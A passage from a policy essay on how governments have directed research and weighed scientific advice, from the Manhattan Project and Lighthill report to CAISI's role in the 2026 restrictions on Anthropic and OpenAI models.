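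Much of this money paid for alternatives in case some methods failed. The Army dropped two of the five methods in 1943, but still tried three ways of enriching uranium at once at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, while making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. In the summer of 1944 the main plants were all in trouble. One kept breaking down, another lacked a vital part, and Hanford was short of fuel. The scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, also learned that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. They had kept a small team on a harder design, so they made it the laboratory's main task and tested it successfully in July 1945. If the Army had backed only plutonium and the simple design, it would have had no bomb in the summer of 1945.

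The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose disappeared. American leaders had feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany never came close and surrendered two months before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he believed there was no German bomb to beat. Almost everyone else stayed, and the government used the bombs against Japan. A state that starts a crash programme because of a rival may carry on after it learns that the rival has fallen behind.

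The American government used some of the same methods in 2020 to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed backed several candidates at once and paid for factories before trials had finished. It succeeded, but Gross and Sampat think the government should also have coordinated research on treatments, tests and hospital care, as OSRD had done for dozens of wartime problems at once.

### Three attempts to direct computing

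By the 1960s, Soviet institutes had designed several good computers, but a program written for one often wouldn't run on another. In late 1967 the government decided to build a single family of compatible machines. Over the next two years, officials settled on copying the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. They hoped to use IBM's large library of software instead of writing their own. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer of the time, warned that copying would keep the country permanently behind.

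The first Soviet copies of IBM computers appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had already announced its next generation. The Soviet Union and its allies built thousands of them. The total cost is uncertain, because ministries and factories in several countries shared the work. The programme achieved its immediate aim of giving customers compatible machines that could run adapted IBM software. But it took engineers and factories away from original designs and tied Soviet computing to IBM's decisions. Poor components and weak factories would have held the country back in any case, so it's hard to say how much of the later gap came from the choice to copy.

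In 1982, Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to overtake IBM with computers that could reason, converse and translate. A new institute in Tokyo, staffed largely by researchers on loan from electronics companies, spent about ¥54 billion (some $400 million) over ten years. It committed itself to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. The institute built computers in which hundreds of processors did this together at great speed.

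Hardly anyone wanted to buy the specialized machines. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that they offered little advantage, and AI researchers were turning towards programs that learned from data. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry gave the software away. The project had trained many researchers, but it left Japan with no lead in either AI or computers.

The same ministry had done much better with memory chips. Between 1976 and 1980 it helped pay for joint research by five rival companies that wanted to catch up with IBM's manufacturing methods. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world market. The five companies had known what kind of chip they wanted to make, and after the joint research they went back to competing for sales.

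The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Its managers scheduled advances in chips, computer design and AI software for each demonstration, but the scientific breakthroughs did not come on time. The vehicle could follow a road near Denver at low speed but had trouble with shadows. In the late 1980s the agency cut much of the AI work and moved towards faster general-purpose computing.

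Some parts of the programme lasted. DARPA helped fund early parallel computers and better speech recognition. Its work on automated planning contributed to a tool that the armed forces used to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials later said that savings from the tool had repaid the agency's whole investment in AI since the 1960s, though this is the agency's estimate of its own success.

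### The Genesis Mission and China

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the American government's largest current attempt to direct research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department wants to double scientific productivity within a decade.

The department soon began choosing and funding projects. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI in science, most of which went to its own national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). A call in early 2026 drew more than 5,000 proposals, which the mission's director, Darío Gil, called a record for the department (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). By July it had chosen 278 teams from 342 institutions and allocated $250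 million (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for building nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. By October the mission had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The department is also building a shared platform where researchers can use AI models, supercomputers and government data. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, the executive order required a demonstration by the middle of 2026. After several delays, the department showed a recorded video in July, which disappointed some of the audience.

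The awards and the platform are means of doing research, and a year is too short to judge the results. The main aim will be hard to judge even in ten years, because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, warned in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that spending cuts at other agencies could undermine the mission. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission. If those reports were true, a count of Genesis discoveries would also have to account for the discoveries that other scientists no longer had the money to make.

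Genesis is also weak evidence on whether a state could direct frontier AI research. It mainly directs scientists who use AI, and the department deals with the AI labs more as a customer than as a director. Gil stresses that its purpose is AI "for science, for engineering", and the platform lets researchers pick from existing models. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Genesis's partners, and reports that the promised speed depends on companies' supercomputers.

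China's government has tried to steer AI development. A 2017 national plan set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then assigned fields to large companies, such as self-driving cars to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent. Local governments added subsidies, computing centres and investment funds.

China's labs are now close behind the American ones, but it isn't clear that the plan is the reason. None of the ministry's first assignments was for the general-purpose language models that now lead the field. DeepSeek, whose models surprised American investors in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research. State support for universities and power supply probably helped such companies, while American export controls on chips held them back, and these effects are hard to separate. CSIS's *The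 Genesis Mission* describes China as keeping up with the United States in scientific publications, research facilities and the supply of talent, and overtaking it in some areas. That is evidence that sustained public investment works, but the state can invest in science without choosing the next model or training method.

### What separates success from failure

The table compares the completed programmes on four conditions that people often give for success, and adds Genesis.

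| Programme | Clear goal | Main customer | Rival approaches | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | Usually, from military needs | Armed forces | Several for the hardest problems | End of the war | Radar and plentiful penicillin, but no synthetic penicillin |
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | US government | Several | None fixed | A bomb in July 1945 |
| Soviet copies of IBM | Machines that run IBM software | Soviet-bloc ministries and factories | Few | None fixed | Thousands of machines, a generation behind |
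| Fifth Generation | Broad, with some speed targets | None committed to buy | Few | 1992 | Working prototypes without a market |
| Strategic Computing | Broad, with three demonstrations | Three armed services | Several | About ten years | Useful parts, but not the promised machines |
| Genesis Mission | Double scientific productivity | Many kinds of researcher | Many | Ten-year aim | Too early to judge |

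Having an end date doesn't explain much about whether state-directed research succeeds. The Manhattan Project succeeded without one, and Japan's Fifth Generation project failed despite having the firmest. A deadline can't make the research work, but it can stop a failed programme from using up more money, as it did in Japan.

A clear goal matters more, but the Soviet programme had one of the clearest goals in the table and still struggled because IBM kept changing the target. A single customer helps if the customer tests the product and can reject it, as soldiers could with radar. Gross and Sampat endorse an older argument that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate research because many companies and households, rather than one government, would have to adopt the results. The Fifth Generation's designers faced a similar problem when they tried to sell their machines.

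Rival approaches saved the bomb project, but the Fifth Generation project had none to fall back on when logic programming lost favour. LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) explains that OSRD funded parallel efforts on problems that were both very uncertain and very valuable, but concentrated work on complex systems such as radar in fewer places. Rivalry can also do harm. Some companies may have hesitated to build plants for natural penicillin because a successful artificial version would have made the plants worthless.

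The maturity of the science separates the cases better than any of these four conditions. Before OSRD began spending, physicists had split the uranium atom and used radio waves to detect aircraft, and doctors knew that penicillin killed bacteria. The Soviet engineers had a working IBM design to follow. Each of these programmes produced something close to what it set out to build, whether or not it was worth building. The Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and the search for artificial penicillin all depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made, in the first two cases about reasoning and vision.

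Five completed programmes are too few to establish a general rule, and they weren't independent of one another. The bomb project grew out of OSRD, and Strategic Computing was partly a reply to the Fifth Generation. People tend to remember programmes that ended in triumph or embarrassment, so modest successes such as Japan's memory-chip research get less attention. Gross and Sampat caution that much of OSRD's history comes from people who ran it, some of whom had policies to promote. The two American wartime programmes also had nearly unlimited money and scientists whose friends and relatives were fighting. Even Bush warned in 1945 against using wartime methods in peacetime, though his conservative politics may have influenced that advice.

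### How frontier AI compares

The labs already know how to make models more capable, with more computing power, better data and improved training. A state that took over their staff and data centres could probably keep improving models in the same way. In that respect, frontier AI resembles the atomic bomb project after the Army took charge, when much of the remaining work was engineering.

Alignment is different because no method is known to work on models far more capable than today's. An official who ordered a solution within three years would be in much the same position as the managers of Strategic Computing. This is a problem for the argument that a directive body could move effort from capability to safety. It could move the people and chips, but judging by the record, it would be better at building a powerful model than at discovering how to control it.

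Some safety work has a clear goal, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or testing whether a safeguard stops a known kind of attack. A state body could commission this work much as OSRD commissioned radar. The search for malaria drugs is a better guide for alignment, since OSRD supported tests of thousands of compounds without knowing which would work. UK AISI's alignment grants follow a similar approach on a small scale.

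Frontier AI has one main customer only if the goal is a military system. A general-purpose model has to serve schools, hospitals and software companies, and no single official knows what they all need. Merging the labs could also reduce the variety of approaches they try. OSRD's contracts would be a better model than the Army's chain of command, because the contractors kept their own laboratories and could try different methods.

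An AI project would also have no obvious end date. The war had a definite end, and OSRD closed within about two years of it. A government that started an AI project to stay ahead of China would never be sure the race was over, and its officials would have reasons to say it wasn't.

Bush and Groves also had a different task from an overseer's. They wanted a weapon or a medicine as soon as possible, and accepted waste and some danger in return for speed. None of the programmes in the table set out mainly to make a dangerous technology safer or to slow it down, so even the successes are weak evidence that a state body could direct research towards those ends.

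## When scientific advice has changed government decisions

People who dispute the claim that governments ignore advice that is costly to follow usually cite the committee of scientists that persuaded the Royal Air Force to adopt radar.

In 1934 Britain's air force had no good way to detect bombers before they reached London. Its best device was a set of concrete mirrors on the coast, which picked up the sound of engines a few minutes before the aircraft arrived. Harry Wimperis, who ran scientific research at the Air Ministry, persuaded his superiors to ask a small group of scientists whether they could do better. Henry Tizard, a chemist who headed Imperial College, chaired the committee, which first met in January 1935. It had no budget and couldn't give orders.

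Wimperis had also asked Robert Watson-Watt, the head of a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could disable a pilot. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that this would take far too much power, but that an aircraft should reflect enough of a radio signal to reveal its position. Tizard's committee backed the idea at once. Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research, wanted a demonstration before funding it. On 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt and Wilkins used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber about eight miles away, and Dowding released about £10,000. By December the Treasury had agreed to pay for the first five stations of a coastal chain. About twenty were working when war began in September 1939.

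Tizard asked for a modest sum to solve a problem Dowding already had, and a cheap test could show whether the idea worked. Dowding took over Fighter Command in 1936, so he later used the system he had paid for.

Tizard also needed a friendly minister. Winston Churchill, then out of office, pressed the government to add his friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, to the committee. Lindemann wanted more effort on other schemes, such as dropping mines in the path of bombers, and two members resigned in protest at his conduct. The air minister, Lord Swinton, then re-formed the committee without Lindemann. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann became the government's most powerful scientist, and Tizard soon lost most of his influence even though he knew as much about air defence as before.

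### The MAUD report in London and Washington

In March 1940, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Most physicists had assumed a bomb would need too much uranium to fit in an aircraft. The British government set up a committee under the physicist George Thomson, later code-named MAUD, to check the idea. Frisch and Peierls couldn't join at first because the authorities classed them as enemy aliens.

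The MAUD Committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It expected a factory to cost about £5 million and the first bomb to be ready as early as the end of 1943. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, recommended the project to Churchill, who approved it at the end of August. The chiefs of staff agreed within days, and an executive from the chemicals company ICI took charge of the work.

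The same advice at first had no effect in America. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Marcus Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this when he visited in August 1941, and began lobbying American scientists. Vannevar Bush, who had also received the British findings directly, took them to President Roosevelt on 9 October, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. The British committee had been able to get the same findings to the prime minister, whereas Briggs had access to the president but did not want to use it.

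The MAUD Committee correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would work, but it was badly wrong about how long the bomb would take to build and how much it would cost. Its success in persuading the government shows that a government will act on advice it finds convincing, even if that advice is partly wrong.

### Two reports that cut off AI research

American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation in the decade or so before 1965, mostly to read Russian science. In 1964 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA asked the National Academy of Sciences whether to keep funding it. The academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven experts under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs.

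Pierce's committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966. It had found no shortage of human translators. Machine translations were harder to understand and less accurate than human ones, and correcting them could cost as much as hiring a translator. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future, and recommended research on linguistics and on tools to help human translators.

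The agencies followed the discouraging half of this advice more closely than the encouraging half. They stopped most of their funding for machine translation, and American research on it shrank to almost nothing for about a decade. ALPAC may not be the only cause, because the government had already ended its support for one of the largest groups, at Georgetown University, in 1963.

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, commissioned a similar review of AI in 1972. It chose Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was known for his work on fluids and had no stake in AI. Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular industrial tasks and to study the brain. He thought that research on general-purpose robots and programs, which was meant to connect these two areas, had failed. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial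 explosion". A program with ten choices at each step has ten billion possible ten-step plans, so a method that works on a few toy blocks may be useless in a factory.

The Science Research Council published Lighthill's report in 1973, together with replies from researchers, and the BBC televised a debate about it. The Council then cut its support for AI research, which survived at only a few British universities. Lighthill was less independent than he seemed. The historian Jon Agar has found that the Council guided him before he started, so the report partly reflected what officials were already inclined to think.

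Neither Pierce nor Lighthill could forbid anyone to work on AI, but they didn't need to, because the state paid for most of the research and could end it by declining to renew grants. A review as damning as Lighthill's would have much less effect on frontier AI today, because private investors could keep funding the research.

Both reviews gave a sound assessment of the methods of their day. But neither predicted programs that learn from huge amounts of text, and governments that relied on the reviews had fewer people working in the field when these programs became practical.

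### The hydrogen bomb

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made America's nuclear weapons. Its chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs used on Japan.

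Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against the programme. They put the chance of building the weapon within five years at better than even. But they objected that the programme would take materials and people away from ordinary atomic bombs, and that the weapon would be useful mainly for destroying whole cities. Six wanted the United States never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted the United States to ask other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon.

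Three of the AEC's five commissioners opposed going ahead and two were in favour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress pressed President Truman to proceed. On 31 January 1950 he met the secretaries of state and defence and the AEC's chairman for about seven minutes. By most accounts he asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that it could, and concluded that he had no choice. He announced the same day that the work would continue.

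Truman rejected his scientific advisers' recommendation against developing the hydrogen bomb because he feared a Soviet monopoly more than the weapon itself. The advisory committee had eminent members, a clear legal position and a timely question, but Truman had no obligation to answer its arguments. These remained secret until the 1970s, so nobody outside the government could press him to respond. Four years after his decision, Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee, lost his security clearance, partly because of this advice.

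The committee had reason to doubt the technology. Calculations during 1950 showed that the design under discussion would probably not work, and the first full test, in November 1952, used an idea that Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller developed in 1951. The better design also weakened Oppenheimer's opposition. A decision against a crash programme in January 1950 might therefore have lasted only until someone found a better design.

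### The Fermi reactor

In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private nuclear power and to license the reactors. In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. An experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier.

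The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, reviewed the plans. In June it told the AEC there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC withheld this advice until one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told Congress about it. When congressional leaders asked for the document, the AEC offered to share it only in confidence. In August the AEC gave the companies a construction permit.

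The AEC's official reason was that the companies could settle the safety questions during construction, before they asked for permission to operate. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1961. The AEC also badly wanted a private reactor. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, believed in private nuclear power, and Democrats in Congress were proposing that the government build reactors itself.

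Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the committee permanent, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and made its reports public. The law also required the AEC to hold a hearing before granting a permit. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but opponents of a reactor would now have that advice at the hearing.

The committee's published advice did not always prevail. In 1964 it concluded that a company could safely build a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault. The AEC's staff publicly disagreed, and the company abandoned the project within days. Under the old arrangements, officials could have settled such a disagreement without outsiders knowing about it.

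The Michigan reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant, and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove that the committee was right about the site, because the committee had objected ten years earlier that nobody yet knew whether the reactor would be safe there.

### Nixon dismisses his science advisers

President Eisenhower brought a committee of leading scientists into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The President's Science Advisory Committee had no budget for research and no power over other agencies, but its chairman saw the president regularly. The committee helped shape the new space agency and, under President Kennedy, advised reducing the use of long-lasting pesticides.

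The committee's position became harder under President Nixon. In 1969 Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a committee member, led a review of the supersonic airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. His panel advised the government to withdraw from the project. Nixon continued it and kept the review secret. Garwin then testified against the aircraft before Congress as a private expert, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Some of the committee's current and former members also publicly opposed Nixon's plan for missile defence.

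In January 1973, after his re-election, Nixon accepted the committee members' resignations and did not replace them. He also abolished the White House science office. He gave efficiency as the reason, but his staff had come to see the scientists as opponents within the administration. Congress restored a science office by law in 1976.

Garwin's advice did not persuade the president, but by going public he persuaded Congress, which controlled the money. Going public also helped to end the committee's role advising the president. A body that relies on one politician's goodwill has good reason to keep quiet about disagreements with him.

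### Who blocked Mythos and Fable

The US government's treatment of three AI models in the summer of 2026 tested how much influence CAISI's advice has. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after the US government, UK AISI and others had helped to attack its safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials about the release several times and nobody had objected.

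Amazon's warning about the jailbreak then achieved in a day what the testing had not. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

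Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, relied on an NSA review of Amazon's findings, which they described as "proof" in calls with Dario Amodei, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The officials decided to block access, and Trump approved the decision soon afterwards, the Washington Examiner reported in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called Amodei at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

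A letter from Lutnick's department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. The department had not previously treated access to a model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

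The technical case looks weak from outside. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tested the jailbreak on known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but so could every other model Anthropic tried. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but independent security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

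Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. If officials were really worried about access to Mythos, even an excellent CAISI evaluation of Fable's safeguards would not have settled the matter.

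### What CAISI contributed

CAISI has published no findings on Fable or Mythos, and Transformer found that its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to block them. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Cairncross was one of the officials behind the June ban on CAISI's public reports, which was meant to last while those officials carried out the executive order. The public would not have known if CAISI's testers had thought the export controls were a mistake.

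CAISI had more influence once the models were offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was abroad. An American official told Axios that Anthropic at first presented its existing changes as sufficient, but that CAISI and the NSA disagreed and the company had to do more. CAISI was still only one of several agencies with a say. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that some of them had cleared Fable, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not.

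Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is a little hard to reconcile with the official's account, though strong safeguards can still have one gap that testers want closed. Anthropic and the official both have reputations to protect, and only CAISI's own reports could settle the matter.

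The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a similar pattern. Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI had been showing it to officials for a month but had not expected them to approve each early customer. The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

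CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The full release came on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the government and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He did not say which changes came from CAISI.

Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both episodes. That seems right about the decisions to restrict the models, but probably too harsh about the decisions to release them. CAISI helped determine what Anthropic had to fix, and its tests came between OpenAI's limited and full releases, although politicians decided when its opinion would matter.

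CAISI did not turn this into lasting influence. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced a letter to Cairncross and the White House science office on 30 June. Fall resigned in July. By November CAISI still had no permanent director and wasn't publishing, and officials had informally asked its staff to report to a White House office, according to ABC News.

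### What gives advice force

Advice worked best when it went to someone who could pay to act on it or save money by following it. Dowding could buy radar, and the Science Research Council could stop funding robots. Advisers on frontier AI rarely have someone like that to advise. The Commerce Department made up for this in June 2026 by keeping Anthropic's models off the market, which made the company care a great deal about what CAISI's testers thought of its safeguards.

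Officials listen to advisers when they have to make a decision by a certain date, but they don't necessarily agree with them. Truman and the AEC both received timely advice and rejected it.

The content of the advice mattered too. Tizard and the MAUD Committee offered the government something it wanted in wartime or on the eve of war. Pierce and Lighthill offered savings. Oppenheimer's committee asked a president to give up a weapon that his main rival might build, and the reactor committee asked the AEC to delay a project it was eager to see succeed. An AI body that advised American labs to stop training larger models while Chinese labs continued would be much closer to Oppenheimer's position than to Tizard's. However, these are famous cases, and advice that officials quietly accept seldom becomes famous, so they may understate how effective advisers are.

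Publishing advice helps mainly advisers who have lost the argument inside government. The radar and bomb committees worked in secret and didn't need publication, but Garwin and the reactor committee did. In none of these cases was the government fully obliged to respond to the advice. The 1957 reactor law came closest, because it required the AEC to hold a hearing with the committee's advice already public.

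The table shows which of these advantages today's bodies have.

| Body | Someone able to act on its advice | A decision waiting for it | Publication | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce secretary, through export controls | In June and July 2026, but under no fixed procedure | Stopped in June 2026 | None |
| UK AISI | Prime minister, who has little power over American labs | Only a lab's own decision to release a model | General reports and some test results | None |
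| NSA | President and senior officials | Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which its own director decides | None, because its tests are classified | None |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, which can fine companies and restrict models | Only after the panel sends an alert | Not required for alerts | None, since the Commission may act on an alert but need not |

Personal access can outweigh everything in the table. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it, after calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) points out that none of the three held office during the negotiations they overturned. The draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models, but the order Trump signed in June allowed at most 30 days.

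Congress could give CAISI the two things it most clearly lacks, publication of its advice and a government duty to respond, much as it strengthened the reactor committee in 1957. Some findings about cyberattacks would have to stay secret, but testers could still publish their overall judgement. Deciding who must respond would be harder. When journalists reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. Officials who deny making a decision can also deny owing anyone reasons for it, so the law would have to cover informal requests to labs as well as formal orders.

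## Who holds the overseeing body to account

On 6 August 1947 President Truman refused to sign a bill to create a National Science Foundation, although the Senate had passed it by 79 votes to 8. He had asked Congress several times for an agency to fund basic research, but he objected to the people this bill put in charge of the money.

Under the bill, Truman would have appointed 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would have chosen nine of themselves as an executive committee, which would normally have appointed the director. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), Truman complained that two layers of part-time boards would separate him from the official running the agency. He added that most members would probably also work for institutions that wanted grants, so even honest awards would arouse suspicion. He thought the agency would be "divorced from control by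 the people". He wanted full-time officials whom the president could hold responsible to make the decisions, with advice from eminent scientists who had little time to spare.

Senator Harley Kilgore, who had complained about OSRD's favoured contractors, had wanted a more accountable agency since 1942. His first bill would have let a wartime office take over research facilities and force companies to license their patents. By 1945 he had a plan for a peacetime agency. It would have a director appointed by the president and an advisory board of officials and members of the public. The government would own the patents from research it paid for, and the agency would have to spread some of its money around the states. Vannevar Bush feared that politicians would end up running science. The bill Truman vetoed was much closer to Bush's plan than to Kilgore's.

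Kilgore and Bush both wanted a body that chose and paid for research, but they disagreed about who could overrule it. The law that Truman signed in May 1950 kept a part-time board of 24 but let the president appoint the director. Truman said it had "satisfactorily met the objections" he had raised, according to the Truman Library (1950).

Accountability to a president can also leave a body with little independence. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the National Science Foundation's entire board on a Friday and gave no reason until the following Monday, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). The agency then had no board, director or deputy director.

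### The Atomic Energy Commission and its committee

Congress tried a different arrangement for atomic energy. The president appointed the Atomic Energy Commission's five full-time members with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Most of the commission's work was secret, so voters and newspapers could not follow it. Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to follow it for them.

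By law, the AEC had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", so it had to volunteer information without being asked and before its decisions were final. The committee could also send its own bills to both houses, a power that joint committees of Congress normally lack. From the 1960s, the AEC needed the committee's authorisation for its whole budget.

The committee mostly used this power to make the AEC go faster. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members championed nuclear submarines and wanted more reactors than the AEC had planned. Several had local reasons to support the AEC's expansion. Clinton Anderson represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos; Henry Jackson represented Washington State, where Hanford made plutonium; and Albert Gore represented Tennessee, where Oak Ridge enriched uranium.

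The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did sometimes restrain the agencies it oversaw. Besides the 1957 law that made the reactor committee's advice public, it held public hearings in 1957 and 1959 that revealed a great deal about radioactive fallout from bomb tests. In late 1960, some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with a single American sentry on guard. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to have electronic locks fitted to the weapons. This was a success, though it corrected the armed forces more than the AEC.

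On balance, the committee did more to promote the AEC's work than to restrain it. It held the AEC closely to account for speed and candour towards Congress, but much less for safety. Other members of Congress could not easily tell whether these priorities were right, because they didn't have access to the same secrets.

### Splitting the dual mandate

After 1954 the AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as license it. The conflict between these two roles became hard to ignore in the early 1970s. Small-scale tests in Idaho had suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At hearings that began in January 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules. Critics also accused the AEC of favouring work on new reactors over research on the safety of existing ones.

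By then the courts had become another check. A 1970 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. The AEC told its licensing boards that they could ignore these effects unless someone raised them. Opponents of a reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to rewrite its rules. The opponents could win because the AEC had issued written rules and a judge could compare them with a law Congress had passed.

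In 1974 Congress split the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a new energy research agency took over the laboratories and the weapons work. The oil crisis was also a motive, since Presidents Nixon and Ford wanted one agency for all kinds of energy research. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the AEC's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator created by the split. The regulator's commissioners have the same legal protection against dismissal as the AEC's had, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the permitted grounds.

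CAISI is also expected to both promote American AI and police it. When Howard Lutnick renamed the unit in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. If CAISI's testers recommended delaying an American model, they would be serving security at the expense of innovation.

### Rules for committees of advisers

By the early 1970s the federal government had more than a thousand advisory committees. Congress suspected that many gave companies a private way to influence officials, and in 1972 it passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act covers groups that advise the president or an agency and include people from outside the government.

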